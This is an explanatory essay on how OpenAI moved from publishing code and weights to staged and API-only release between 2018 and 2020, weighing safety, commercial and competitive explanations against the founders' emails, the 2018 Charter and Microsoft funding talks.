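# OpenAI's move away from open release, 2018 to 2020, and its capped-profit conversion

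## What OpenAI released before 2019, and three explanations for the change

OpenAI is an American artificial intelligence developer, best known for the chatbot ChatGPT. It began in December 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory, co-chaired by the start-up investor Sam Altman and Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX. For three years it published papers and software, and in June 2018 it published a trained language model, a program that has learned from a large body of text to predict the next word. In February 2019 it announced a stronger successor, GPT-2, but held back the full version until November. In March 2019 it set up a company that could pay returns to investors. In June 2020 it offered the next model, GPT-3, only as a paid online service. The order of these events is weaker evidence than it seems for the common view that OpenAI became less open because it had started to need money.

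OpenAI, Inc. (the OpenAI Nonprofit) is a charity whose first donors committed $1 billion, of which OpenAI (2015) expected to spend "only a tiny fraction" in the next few years. That expectation did not last because larger models need far more computing power, and a charity cannot sell shares to pay for it. On 11 March 2019 OpenAI announced OpenAI LP, a partnership under the charity's control that could take investment and pay limited returns, an arrangement it called "capped-profit".

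### What a laboratory can publish

A laboratory can publish one part of an AI system and keep the rest, so calling a system "open" is vague without saying which parts the laboratory published.

| What the laboratory provides | What an outsider can do with it | What stays out of reach |
|---|---|---|
| Paper | Learn the method and try to rebuild it | Any detail the paper leaves out |
| Code | Rerun the method, find its bugs, build on it | The trained model, unless the outsider pays to train one |
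| Weights (the numbers a model learns in training) | Run, copy and alter the model without asking anyone | Retraining it from scratch |
| Training data | See what the model learned from; train another | The computing power that training takes |
| Environment (a simulated task with rules and a score) | Test other programs on the same task | The laboratory's own solution |
| API (an interface to a model on the developer's computers) | Send text and get text back | The model itself |

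According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), published weights let people who could never afford to train such a system study and adapt it, but they also let malicious users remove the developer's safeguards. Nobody can recall published weights, because copies remain on other people's disks even if a hosting site takes the file down.

Nobody can rebuild a model from its weights alone. That takes the training code and data, which developers may withhold to protect a competitive advantage, according to *Beyond the Binary* (2026). A few groups publish everything. The Swiss model in *Apertus 1.5* (2026) comes with its weights, its code and a list of its training datasets, all of them public. The meaning of "open" is not settled. *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (2026) reserves "fully open source" for releases this complete and puts weights without data in a separate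 category.

An API gives outside researchers much less. In *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?*, Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026) assessed which scientific questions researchers can answer about a model that only returns text. This access is enough to show that some model can do a given task. It is unreliable for comparing models, because the developer can change the system without notice, and it is no use for studying a model's internal mechanisms. The paper cites a test of how well GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 recognised prime numbers in March 2023 and, in updated versions, that June. Scores differed by as much as 60%. Nobody can repeat the test because the GPT-3.5 versions it used have since gone offline.

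Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, placed these choices on a six-level scale: fully closed, staged, hosted on the developer's own site, available through an API, downloadable, and fully open. On that scale, OpenAI made the first GPT downloadable in 2018, released GPT-2 in stages until it was also downloadable, and offered GPT-3 only through an API.

### The starting point, 2015 to 2018

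OpenAI promised less openness in writing than its later reputation suggests. In the launch statement of 11 December 2015, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, its first chief technology officer and research director, wrote that researchers would be "strongly encouraged to publish their work, whether as papers, blog posts, or code". They added that OpenAI would share its patents, "if any", with the world. They did not say that researchers had to publish, and they did not mention weights or training data.

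The founders tied their promise on publishing to OpenAI's legal form. They wrote that, as a nonprofit, OpenAI aimed to build value "for everyone rather than shareholders", and the next sentence was about publishing. Fortune (2015) quoted the passage that day as a response to the problem of commercial interests steering research even when it is published in papers. The founders had therefore already made the link that critics later drew when they blamed the company for the closure.

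Altman went further in an interview with the journalist Steven Levy, excerpted on the website of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk: "Anything the group develops will be available to everyone." Levy asked whether that would also help a "Dr. Evil". Musk replied that the founders had debated the point "quite a bit", and Altman argued that many AIs, used by many people, would stop the occasional bad one. In 2015, then, the founders publicly argued that openness would make AI safer. If OpenAI later became less open for safety reasons, its leaders had either changed their minds or never fully believed this argument.

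The legal documents were vaguer. The certificate of incorporation had a qualified clause on open source, and OpenAI's *Initial Registration Form* (2017), which California's charity regulator received that August, described an organisation that "wants to openly share its plans and capabilities along the way".

OpenAI first shared tools. In April 2016 it released Gym, a free collection of environments for reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a program (an "agent") learns by trial and error from rewards. One reason for sharing them was that groups who each write their own version of a task cannot compare their results, since a small difference in the reward or the permitted moves can drastically change the task's difficulty. Gym gave every environment a version number, and a new number whenever the task changed. According to *OpenAI Gym* (2016), its developers also encouraged users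 to post their source code and instructions for repeating their results. Gym was not fully open, because its simulated robots ran on MuJoCo, another developer's proprietary software.

Universe followed on 5 December 2016. It let an agent operate ordinary programs as a person does, by seeing the screen's pixels and using a virtual keyboard and mouse. According to OpenAI's *Universe* (2016), the release included the connecting software, a starter agent that learned Pong in an hour, and 1,000 Flash games that OpenAI distributed with the rightsholders' consent. Only 100 of the games had a reward function, which an agent needs to learn by trial and error. In *Issue 19* of his newsletter, Jack Clark (2016) called environments and computation AI's new "strategic battleground". Clark worked on the release at OpenAI, so at least one person there was thinking about rivalry while OpenAI was still purely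 a charity and was giving environments away.

Baselines, released in May 2017, was mainly code. OpenAI (2017) had found subtle bugs in six of ten popular reimplementations of reinforcement-learning algorithms. Its own first attempt at the Atari game Seaquest went badly because a mistake in converting the screen to grey had erased the fish. The first release contained working versions of DQN, a game-playing algorithm from Google's DeepMind, and three variants. It also included some trained agents to download, so OpenAI was already publishing trained models a year before the first GPT. OpenAI gave up little by releasing a careful copy of a rival's published algorithm. The later list in OpenAI's *Baselines* also includes PPO, an algorithm of OpenAI's own, which is better evidence of generosity.

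The first GPT is the baseline for the later releases because GPT-2 and GPT-3 descend directly from it. The model first learned to predict the next word in a large collection of books ("pre-training"), and the researchers then adjusted it on small labelled datasets for particular tasks such as answering questions ("fine-tuning"). It beat the previous best results on 9 of 12 tasks.

OpenAI published some parts of this work and left out others:

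- Paper: yes, in detail. Radford, Narasimhan and colleagues, in *Improving Language Understanding by Generative Pre-Training*, gave the size of the network, the learning rates and the number of passes through the data.
- Weights: yes. The Ecosyste.ms directory lists a 404-megabyte repository of "code and model", which OpenAI created on 11 June 2018 under the MIT licence, a permissive one that allows commercial use.
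- Code: in part. According to SourceForge's *finetune-transformer-lm* entry, it centres on fine-tuning and on one result, a test of choosing the right ending for a short story. It does not cover the expensive pre-training.
- Training data: OpenAI named it but did not release it. It was BooksCorpus, a set of more than 7,000 unpublished books that other researchers had compiled.

OpenAI also published the amount of computing used to train the model. Eight graphics processors, each capable of 12 trillion operations a second, ran for 30 days at about a third of capacity. This came to 0.96 petaflop-days, where one petaflop-day is a quadrillion operations a second for one day. OpenAI said it was releasing the model "so others can avoid" this month of training.

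Published weights let outsiders check a developer's claims and try ideas the developer never had, and outsiders did both with OpenAI's model. Hugging Face, a company that now hosts AI models, rewrote the program in PyTorch and added a script to import the weights, according to Ecosyste.ms' *PyTorch implementation of OpenAI's Finetuned Transformer Language Model*. By August a blogger had repeated the story-ending result with a third set of tools, in *Reproducing SOTA Commonsense Reasoning Result in fast.ai* (2018), and had then tried combining the model with another method, without good results.

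In its June 2018 announcement, OpenAI listed three drawbacks of the model: it needed a lot of computing power, it learned from text, which is an incomplete and biased source of knowledge, and it performed unreliably on unfamiliar inputs. OpenAI did not mention misuse. It named "more compute and data" as the way forward, so a larger and more expensive successor was already the obvious next step.

### Three explanations

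On the structure explanation, OpenAI moved away from open release because it became a company with investors. Investors want revenue, and few people will pay for access to a model they can download. If this is right, OpenAI should have begun restricting releases when the company was formed, or when managers started preparing for it. It should withhold whatever it can sell, for as long as the product earns money, and keep releasing research tools. It can also keep publishing papers, since they advertise the product. However, Google had shareholders throughout, and it published the weights of BERT and T5, two language models that Michaelov and colleagues give as examples from the days when such models were mainly scientific artifacts. Having investors is therefore not enough to make a laboratory withhold its models, though having a language model to sell might be.

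The safety explanation is that OpenAI feared misuse of its models or unsafe copies of them. If so, we would expect closure to begin with the first model that could do real harm, regardless of the company's legal form at the time, while harmless work such as a collection of Atari games stayed open. We would expect closure to end when the feared misuse failed to appear, or when someone else published an equally strong model and withholding no longer protected anybody. Because released weights can't be recalled, we would also expect the most caution about weights, and perhaps a release in stages. An API fits this explanation because the developer can cut off a customer who abuses it, but it fits the structure explanation equally well because the developer can charge for access.

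The competition explanation is that OpenAI wanted to stop richer rivals from using its results, and would have wanted this even if it had remained a charity. If so, it should have become less open once it had a result that a rival would want to copy, and more open again once rivals had caught up. It should mainly have withheld the training details, the data and the evidence about which approaches work. Keeping the weights from Google achieves little, because Google can afford to train its own model from a good description. A laboratory that publishes a full paper but withholds the weights is not acting as if Google were its main worry.

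OpenAI's later open releases help only a little in choosing between the explanations. It published the full GPT-2 model in November 2019, eight months after it announced the capped-profit company, which is some evidence against the idea that investors made it close everything at once. That evidence is weak, though, because OpenAI was not selling GPT-2. The next language models whose weights it published, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, came in August 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. By then Chinese developers were giving away strong models, so this return to open release fits the competition explanation and the safety explanation about equally well.

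### Why the dates cannot settle it

The structure explanation is still possible even though OpenAI withheld GPT-2 in February 2019 and didn't announce the company until March. Lawyers have to draft a partnership, a board has to approve it and investors have to negotiate before it is announced, so the people who decided about GPT-2 may well have known what was coming. The idea itself was much older. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* reproduces a message from November 2015, before OpenAI's launch, in which Musk suggested a standard corporation with "a parallel nonprofit".

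The timing of GPT-3's release also doesn't show that OpenAI withheld the weights for commercial reasons. GPT-3 went on sale fifteen months after OpenAI announced its capped-profit company, which is consistent with a commercial motive. But GPT-3 was also much more capable than GPT-2, so a laboratory with no investors and a strong fear of misuse could have withheld the weights in the same month.

Both problems arise because language models were the OpenAI projects most open to misuse and also the easiest to sell. Their ability to write fluent text on any subject can be used for spam and propaganda or for advertising copy and answers to customers, and improving that ability makes them more useful for both. The safety and structure explanations therefore apply to the same models in the same years, and both would lead OpenAI to keep the weights and rent out access.

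More than one explanation could be true. Someone at OpenAI could have feared misuse, worried about Google and wanted revenue at the same time. The important question is whether OpenAI would have moved away from open release without the capped-profit company. The dates of public announcements are poor evidence on this question. Better evidence includes reasons that OpenAI's leaders wrote down before they had investors to please, projects that were hard to misuse but worth money or easy to misuse but worth little, and other developers who faced the same choice under a different legal form.

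## The founders' private emails about openness, 2015 to 2018

OpenAI's founders were already discussing what not to publish in June 2015, before the laboratory had a name and nearly four years before OpenAI LP. Their emails are public because Musk, who left the board in February 2018, sued OpenAI, Altman and Brockman in 2024. OpenAI responded by publishing some of the correspondence in *OpenAI and Elon Musk* (March 2024) and *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit* (December 2024). More emails came out in court papers, and a member of the forum LessWrong combined the two sets, with dates and recipients, in the *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*.

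| Date | From and to | Content | Reason given | How it became public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 June 2015 | Altman to Musk | Keep discussing what to open-source | None | Court papers |
| 20 November 2015 | Altman to Musk | Board must consent before OpenAI releases dangerous technology | Safety | OpenAI, December 2024 |
| 2 January 2016 | Sutskever to Musk, Altman and Brockman | Share everything for now, less later | Recruitment for sharing, safety for stopping | OpenAI, March 2024, and court papers |
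| 21 March 2016 | Brockman to Musk | Give research away now, perhaps hold back dangerous work later | Safety | Court papers |
| 20 July 2017 | Sutskever to Musk and Brockman | DeepMind used an OpenAI algorithm | None | Court papers |
| 31 January 2018 | Brockman to Musk | OpenAI does not encourage paper writing | None | OpenAI, December 2024 |
| 31 January 2018 | Karpathy to Musk | Open research may help Google for free | Competition | OpenAI, March 2024, without Karpathy's name; later court papers |

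### Before the launch

The rivalry with Google predates any plan for publishing. On 25 May 2015 Altman wrote to Musk that humanity would almost certainly develop AI, so it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested a nonprofit, so that the technology would belong to the world.

In his email of 24 June, Altman proposed that a foundation own the technology and that five people govern it: himself, Musk, Bill Gates and two other technology billionaires. The five would decide how to use the technology for the good of the world when the answer was not obvious. He also proposed an "ongoing conversation" about what to open-source and what to keep back. He gave no reason for keeping anything back, though he had called safety "a first-class requirement" a few lines earlier. Musk replied, "Agree on all."

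In October 2015, according to The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026), Altman proposed a Safety Board that would act as a "second key" for releasing anything dangerous. On 20 November he told Musk that the bylaws would require the board's consent before OpenAI released any technology that "potentially compromises the safety of humanity", and that researchers' employment contracts would refer to the rule. In his reply, Musk wrote only about corporate structure and pay, suggesting a standard corporation with a parallel nonprofit, and did not comment on the consent rule.

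Three weeks later Altman told Levy that anything the group developed would be available to everyone. That seems to conflict with a rule he had just proposed for stopping some releases. Perhaps he thought dangerous technology was so far off that the exception did not matter yet. Or the founders may have been simplifying for the people they wanted to hire. Musk wrote to Altman on 8 December that the "whole point" of the launch announcement was to attract top talent. Brockman had written in November that entering the field as a neutral group, "looking to collaborate widely", was the best way to become a leading research institution.

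Two other emails from these weeks suggest that the promise of openness was more than advertising. The Verge reports that Musk wanted to call the laboratory "Freemind" because the name suggested digital intelligence "freely available to all", which he saw as the opposite of what DeepMind was doing. On 8 December Altman, who would later run the company, sent Musk a draft of the announcement. It said that OpenAI could concentrate on spreading AI as broadly as possible "because we don't have any financial obligations". The launch statement made the same link between legal form and openness.

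### "Yup"

On 2 January 2016 Musk received an email congratulating him on a SpaceX rocket landing. The sender also wrote that open-sourcing AI was no "panacea" for the safety problem and was "actually very dangerous", and that he would like to hear Musk's counter-arguments. The *OpenAI Email Archives* hides the sender's name, but the trial copy, reproduced in Internal Tech Emails' *Steve Jobs and hiring* (2026), names him as Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind.

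Hassabis linked to Scott Alexander's *Should AI Be Open?* (2015), an essay on the blog Slate Star Codex. Alexander granted that openness makes sense if AI improves slowly and stays easy to control, since many people would then have comparable systems and nobody could dominate. He worried about a "hard takeoff", in which AI goes from harmless to far beyond human ability within weeks or months. He imagined two developers, Dr. Good, who tests his system until he is sure it is safe, and Dr. Amoral, who moves faster because he doesn't bother. Dr. Good can win only with a head start, which he would lose by publishing his methods. Alexander also doubted that anyone could patch a powerful AI after it went wrong, the way Google patches its maps. He ended by hoping that OpenAI's leaders had "a process for deciding which results not to share too quickly". Altman had described such a process to Musk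 four weeks before the essay appeared.

Musk forwarded the message to Altman, Brockman and Sutskever six minutes after it arrived. Sutskever replied 48 minutes later, summarising Alexander's argument accurately and not disputing it. As OpenAI got closer to building AI, he wrote, "it will make sense to start being less open". He said the "Open" in the name meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it was built, but that it was "totally OK to not share the science". He added in parentheses that sharing everything was "definitely the right strategy in the short and possibly medium term" for recruitment. Musk answered "Yup" five minutes later.

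This email is the best early evidence for the safety explanation. Three years before the capped-profit company existed, Sutskever, who was still chief scientist when OpenAI withheld GPT-2, wrote that he expected OpenAI to publish less as the technology grew more powerful. His remark in parentheses is more awkward for OpenAI. The founders had just told the public that spreading AI widely would make it safer, but Sutskever, writing privately to the two men who had made that argument, did not use it and instead defended sharing as a way to hire people.

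If that was the real reason, the change in structure could have reduced openness in a second way, unrelated to selling models. As a charity, OpenAI had no shares to give its staff, and it was competing for them with companies that did. In February 2016 Brockman listed the standard offer as a salary of $175,000 plus a bonus of $125,000, payable in cash or in the stock of Altman's or Musk's other companies. He noted that one of the founders had received a verbal offer of about $1.25 million a year from Facebook's AI laboratory. The freedom to publish would have been one of the few things OpenAI could offer at no cost. A company that could grant its own equity would have less need to rely on that freedom to attract staff. This is an inference from what Sutskever wrote, and no founder drew it in the published emails.

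In its March 2024 post, OpenAI quoted Sutskever as evidence that Musk "understood the mission did not imply open-sourcing AGI" (artificial general intelligence, OpenAI's term for systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work). The quotation stops at "not share the science", followed by an ellipsis and Musk's reply, "Yup". It leaves out the parenthesis, in which Sutskever called full sharing right for the time being because it helped with hiring. It also leaves out his opening sentence about hard takeoff, which would have helped OpenAI by showing that he was thinking about safety. OpenAI did not hide the full text, though, and the software developer Simon Willison (2024) posted the whole passage, including the parenthesis, on his blog the next day.

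Musk's reply, "Yup," is weaker evidence than OpenAI's lawyers suggested when they raised it with him at the 2026 trial. He was answering a message that contained at least three separate claims, and the whole exchange, from Hassabis's email to Musk's reply, took 59 minutes. The reply does make it difficult for Musk to argue that he had never heard of the plan to become less open, but it doesn't show whether he had thought about it.

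### Brockman's answers for WIRED

In March 2016 a fact checker for the magazine WIRED asked Brockman whether it was accurate to say that OpenAI was giving away all of its research. Brockman sent his draft answer to Musk for approval on 21 March. He wrote that OpenAI thought giving its research away was the best approach in the short term, but that later it might be better "not to immediately share a potentially dangerous technology". He added that OpenAI would still give away all the benefits of the research. Musk replied, "Sounds good."

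This is close to what Sutskever had written in January, including the distinction between sharing the science and sharing its fruits, but the reasons differ. Brockman told the fact checker that many AI agents of about equal ability could keep one bad actor in check, which was the public argument from the launch. He did not mention hiring, though one would not expect him to mention it to a journalist. Since he drafted these answers for a magazine, the founders probably did not regard the plan to hold back dangerous work as a secret.

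In May 2016, according to The Verge, Brockman told Musk that Google's policy staff wanted to talk because they feared OpenAI would persuade the public that closed-source AI was wrong. He planned to reassure them, and wrote to Musk that OpenAI had no objection to proprietary work and that "we may even generate revenue ourselves one day". In November 2015, Musk had described a charity that would eventually take in more than it spent and put the surplus in reserve. So the founders were thinking about revenue before OpenAI had investors. This complicates the explanation that OpenAI became less open because its structure changed, since a charity can also charge for access to a model.

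### Google, computing power and free research

Between 2016 and 2017 Sutskever changed his view of what drives AI progress, and this changed the case for publishing. In February 2016 he told Musk that powerful ideas came from top people, and that large computing clusters were useful but "play a less important role". On that view publishing makes sense because it attracts the people who produce the ideas. By June 2017 he was writing that "95% of progress comes from the ability to run big experiments quickly". He had seen new techniques combine hundreds of processors on a single experiment, which meant that a laboratory needed a cluster 10 to 100 times larger than before to stay competitive. If progress depends mainly on computing power, a published idea is most useful to whoever has the most computers, which in 2017 was Google. OpenAI had 600 graphics processors, and Sutskever estimated that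 Google Brain had around 100,000.

In a progress report of 20 July 2017, Sutskever told Musk and Brockman that DeepMind had "directly used one of our algorithms" to produce its results on parkour, in which simulated bodies learn to run and jump over obstacles. The algorithm was an older version of PPO, which OpenAI also gave away in Baselines. Sutskever listed this as good news, alongside a trick image that fooled a camera from every angle, and added that DeepMind's papers openly acknowledged the debt. He seems to have been proud of it, though the email has since become part of the story of OpenAI's fear of Google. His plans for the coming weeks, in the same email, included "Designing the for-profit structure".

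Musk sounded less comfortable the next day. He sent Brockman and Sutskever a newspaper article on China's ambitions in AI and commented, "They will do whatever it takes to obtain what we develop." He thought it might be "another reason to change course". Brockman agreed completely and proposed that OpenAI remain a research nonprofit until the end of 2017, become a for-profit research and hardware company in 2018, and later turn into a government project. This exchange comes closer than any other email from these years to linking secrecy with a change of legal form. But neither man mentioned publishing, and that month they were mainly discussing how to pay for computers. Eight days earlier, Brockman had reported that Musk doubted whether a nonprofit was still the right structure.

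The negotiations over that company ran until late September 2017 and failed, chiefly over how much control Musk would have. The emails in the *OpenAI Email Archives* cover board seats, shares, the post of chief executive and the danger that one person would end up controlling AGI. Nobody in them proposes publishing less once investors arrive, or promises investors that OpenAI will. This counts only modestly against the structure explanation, because these talks were among the founders and the subject would have come up with outside investors. Brockman and Sutskever also admitted on 20 September that they had let the prospect of "financial return 2-3 years down the line" drive their decisions.

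On 31 January 2018, Andrej Karpathy sent Musk a chart of submissions to ICLR, a leading deep-learning conference. Google had 83, and the strongest universities had 20 to 30 each. Karpathy had been a founding member of OpenAI, but The Verge reports that Musk had hired him away to Tesla the previous June. Musk forwarded the chart to OpenAI's leaders and told them they were on "a path of certain failure relative to Google".

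In his answer that night, Brockman wrote "We don't encourage paper writing" while defending OpenAI against a chart that ranked laboratories by number of papers. The line seems to contradict the launch statement, but he meant that OpenAI did not aim for volume, and he guessed that its accepted papers per submitting author would be the highest in the field. He gave neither danger nor rivalry as a reason. Elsewhere in the email he listed openness among OpenAI's assets. To keep "the moral high ground", he wrote, OpenAI should try its best to remain a nonprofit, and researchers should see it as a source of public goods that kept other laboratories "honest and open via leading by example". The line about papers is therefore weak evidence of a turn to secrecy, but it shows that by early 2018 OpenAI's managers were not pushing people to publish.

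Karpathy wrote to Musk again an hour later, in the clearest statement of the competition explanation from inside the founders' circle. He argued that progress in AI came mainly from computing power, data and infrastructure, while the core algorithms had hardly changed since the 1990s. In his view, anyone could quickly rebuild an advance published in a paper, but a new algorithm did little without the scale to exploit it, and Google had that scale. DeepMind alone had spent about $250 million in 2016, not counting computers, and Google's parent company had made a profit of about $20 billion. He concluded that a laboratory that could not seriously compete but kept doing research in the open "might in fact be making things worse" by helping Google "for free".

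Karpathy's argument applies to a charity as much as to a company. He was wary of investors, who might push "in the wrong directions", and proposed instead that Tesla could fund the research from its car sales. He did not recommend that OpenAI stop publishing, and his objection to open research applied only to a laboratory too poor to compete.

Musk forwarded Karpathy's email to Sutskever and Brockman a few hours later, commenting that Karpathy was "exactly right", and left the board within three weeks. The archive contains no reply from Sutskever or Brockman on the point about open research. Karpathy and Musk, who made the competitive argument most plainly, had no part in the decision about GPT-2 a year later. Sutskever and Brockman, who did take part, had read the email. But in June 2018, less than five months after they received it, OpenAI published the first GPT with its weights and a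 detailed paper, which a laboratory worried about helping Google for free would avoid.

### Who chose the emails

Both sides in the lawsuit published these emails to support their cases. OpenAI wanted to show that Musk had accepted a less open laboratory and had wanted a company of his own. Musk wanted to show that the others had promised him an open charity. Fortune (2024) called OpenAI's first release "a brief selection of damaging emails", and OpenAI warned that more would follow if the case went on. The 2026 trial added to the collection but did not complete it. *Pretrial Order No 1 in Musk v. Altman* (2026) required the lawyers to publish each exhibit that the court admitted, so the new material was still limited to what one party or the other had found useful.

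The two sides were hostile, and either could publish the rest of a thread that the other had cut short, which gives some protection against doctored quotations. The redactions differ between copies. OpenAI's version of Brockman's email of 31 January 2018 blanks out a list of possible board members. The court version keeps his remark that Hassabis had created the Partnership on AI, a cooperative body for AI developers, "to steal OpenAI's thunder". Such cuts make OpenAI look less preoccupied with DeepMind than it was, but they do not change what anyone wrote about publishing.

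The bigger gap is that nearly every surviving message is to or from Musk or his staff. The archive lacks discussions among OpenAI's own researchers about what to release, which are the most likely to contain the reasons that mattered. Musk was also an important donor who worried constantly about DeepMind, so the founders had reason to mention recruitment and rivalry to him. They settled delicate matters by phone or in person. In December 2018 Altman offered to talk to Musk about fundraising and hardware but wrote that he would "prefer not to put either of those in email".

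The emails are most useful as evidence against the claim that OpenAI invented its safety reasons after it had investors. In the autumn of 2015, Altman was already planning a veto over dangerous releases, and by March 2016 Sutskever and Brockman both expected to withhold some work. That was eight years before the lawsuit gave them a motive to cite safety.

Whether OpenAI acted on Sutskever's plan is harder to trace. For two and a half years after January 2016, it mostly did what he had recommended for the short term, releasing Gym, Baselines and the first GPT. For the longer term, he gave no date for closing and no test for when AI was close enough to justify it. In July 2017 he forecast that once researchers found the right algorithm, overnight experiments might have a real chance of producing AGI in as little as four years, so he could sincerely have decided in 2019 that the time had come.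 Someone who wanted to protect a product could have cited the same plan. In April 2018 OpenAI stated in its Charter that it expected to publish less, again without giving a date.

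## The April 2018 Charter and the fundraising plans of the same months

The Charter is a short statement of the principles that OpenAI promised to follow on the way to AGI. OpenAI published it on 9 April 2018, according to The Verge, eleven months before it announced OpenAI LP. The Charter ends by committing OpenAI to "providing public goods that help society navigate the path to AGI". At the time, this included publishing most of its AI research, but OpenAI expected "safety and security concerns" to reduce its "traditional publishing in the future" and to make sharing research on safety, policy and standards more important.

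### What OpenAI committed itself to

In the Charter, OpenAI committed to providing public goods and mentioned publishing "most" of its AI research only as its current way of doing so. It could stop publishing without breaking the Charter as long as it gave the public something else of value, such as free tools or safety advice. The word "most" also allowed for research it was already withholding.

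The Charter forecasts that OpenAI will withhold some research, but it does not say which research, how dangerous a result would have to be, or who would decide. Altman had planned in 2015 to make the board approve any dangerous release, but the Charter contains no such rule. It is more specific about competition. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does, OpenAI promises to stop competing with that project and help it. The Charter gives "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as a typical trigger.

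OpenAI also left "traditional publishing" undefined. Most AI researchers in 2018 would have taken it to mean papers and perhaps code. OpenAI did not mention weights, but ten months later it relied on the same sentence when it withheld GPT-2's.

The commitment on safety research is firmer. Under another heading, OpenAI promised to drive "the broad adoption of such research across the AI community". A laboratory worried about accidents would have reason to promise this, because a safety method protects people only if other developers use it. The promise would make equal sense for one worried about revenue or competition from Google, since few customers would pay for a paper on standards and a rival would gain little from reading one.

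Nine days after the Charter came out, Jack Clark, OpenAI's strategy and communications director, presented it to a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives and explained the worry about misuse. Clark (2018), in *Written Testimony of Jack Clark*, described deepfakes, videos in which software puts one person's face on another's body, and imagined the same being done to a politician. He also cited *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a report that OpenAI and many others had published that February, which considered AI-assisted hacking and cleaning robots that deliver bombs. He argued that ordinary controls would not work because AI is software that spreads widely and runs on standard computers. He therefore wanted developers to "think twice before releasing something that can be trivially repurposed for negative uses". OpenAI later applied similar reasoning to GPT-2, although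 Clark's examples of fakery were images, audio and video rather than text.

OpenAI gave no competitive or commercial reason for publishing less. It mentioned competition only as a danger, a race that would leave no time for safety precautions. But it also wrote that it "must be on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" to influence how AI affects society, and a laboratory that believes this has a motive to keep its best results from rivals, whether or not it says so. Brockman and Sutskever had received Karpathy's email about helping Google "for free" on 1 February. They may have left out its argument because they disagreed with it, or because they thought it would read badly beside a promise to stop competing. Clark told Congress that commercial secrecy was a problem among makers of self-driving cars, which were hiding their performance figures as proprietary data.

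### What OpenAI offered in return for money

OpenAI had already tried to trade technology for computing power. Under a 2016 deal, it paid $10 million for $60 million worth of computing on Microsoft's Azure cloud, and it was on course to use this up in half the expected three years. In August 2017, Altman asked Microsoft for more computing, worth about $300 million at list prices, so that OpenAI could train a team of five programs to play the video game Dota 2. Jason Zander, a Microsoft executive, calculated that this would cost Microsoft about $150 million and called it "a non-starter".

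Altman then proposed a partnership with Xbox, Microsoft's games division, according to emails in PC Gamer's *Microsoft might be all-in on OpenAI now*. He offered to share OpenAI's technology and intellectual property in exchange for more sponsorship of the Dota work. Brett Tanzer, who passed the offer on to his colleagues, wrote that Altman hoped it would bring reinforcement learning to Microsoft's game platform sooner and set the platform apart from competitors. The Xbox team was interested but would not cover the extra $35 million to $50 million in computing.

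Altman made this offer between August 2017 and January 2018, months before the Charter. He was already bargaining with OpenAI's technology when OpenAI was a charity without investors. According to Tanzer, the offer was not exclusive, and Microsoft could already download OpenAI's published algorithms, so Altman may have been offering little more than help in using them. But to set its games apart, Microsoft needed something its competitors lacked.

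On 10 January 2018 Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, complained that the company was renting out hardware at a discount with "no real learning/feedback cycle back to our work". The worst case for Zander, another Microsoft executive, was that OpenAI would move to Amazon's cloud and produce "some big new innovation that is shared with our competition". A sponsor with these concerns would see openly published research as a poor return on tens of millions of dollars.

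OpenAI's own plan that winter was an initial coin offering (ICO), a sale of digital tokens to the public. Altman reported that the safety team had "a lot of concerns", and on 31 January Musk refused to support the ICO because he thought it would destroy OpenAI's credibility. Brockman replied the same night that talks with possible backers had shown an appetite for donations and a "very large appetite for investments". He added that Altman was working on a structure that did not rely on a public offering.

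Shivon Zilis, who worked for Musk, recorded how that structure developed. According to The Verge, when Musk left the board she asked him whether she should stay "close and friendly" with OpenAI to keep information flowing, and he said yes. Her notes in the *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* are therefore second-hand, but she was writing privately to an employer who wanted accurate information.

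On 25 March she told Musk that Altman had dropped the token sale and was considering letting four or five large companies invest, with returns capped at 50 times their investment if OpenAI reached "some semblance of money-making AGI". On 23 April she wrote that Altman planned to sell equity with a fixed maximum return through a "rather unique subsidiary structure". He wanted to move on a first round within four to six weeks, and most of the money would probably come from Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn.

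Zilis wrote in these notes that the large companies "apparently seem willing just for access reasons", but did not say what they wanted access to. If it was OpenAI's technology, OpenAI could sell that access only by not publishing the technology, and the capped investment would have rewarded secrecy from the start. The companies may instead have wanted to get to know the researchers or see results a few months early, neither of which requires much secrecy. In the end, Hoffman and the venture-capital firm Khosla Ventures led the first round, not the large companies.

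### Kevin Scott's email

Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, heard in early March that OpenAI planned a commercial arm. On 7 March he emailed Nadella and others: "I wonder if the big OpenAI donors are aware of these plans?" GeekWire, a technology news site that reviewed more than 200 documents from the lawsuit, reported that he could not imagine that donors had "ideologically" funded "an open effort" to gather talent so that OpenAI could "build a closed, for profit thing on its back".

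Musk's lawyers used the email to argue that Microsoft had known OpenAI was abandoning its nonprofit mission. Scott testified on 13 May 2026, GeekWire reported, that he had been asking whether OpenAI had the standing to pursue the commercial plans it was pitching, not raising larger questions about its mission. Microsoft and OpenAI were both behind Google, OpenAI had recently moved from Azure to Google's cloud, and he feared the talks would be "a big distraction". The donor he had in mind was his friend Hoffman, who sits on Microsoft's board. Later in 2018, over dinner with Altman, Scott learned that Hoffman was investing in the new company and joining the nonprofit's board.

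Scott also testified that when he wrote the email, he did not know whether OpenAI was releasing its technology as open source. Musk's lawyer then showed him an earlier message in which Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientist, wrote that OpenAI had "been sharing their work openly, per their basic tenet". Scott confirmed that he had received it.

His explanation fits his question about the donors better than it fits the next sentence, which contrasts an "open" effort with a "closed" company. He also had a reason to play the email down, because Microsoft was a defendant. But Microsoft's executives did use "open" loosely. The day after OpenAI's launch in 2015, Nadella wondered how the laboratory could be truly "open" if it was tied only to Amazon's cloud, a complaint unrelated to publishing.

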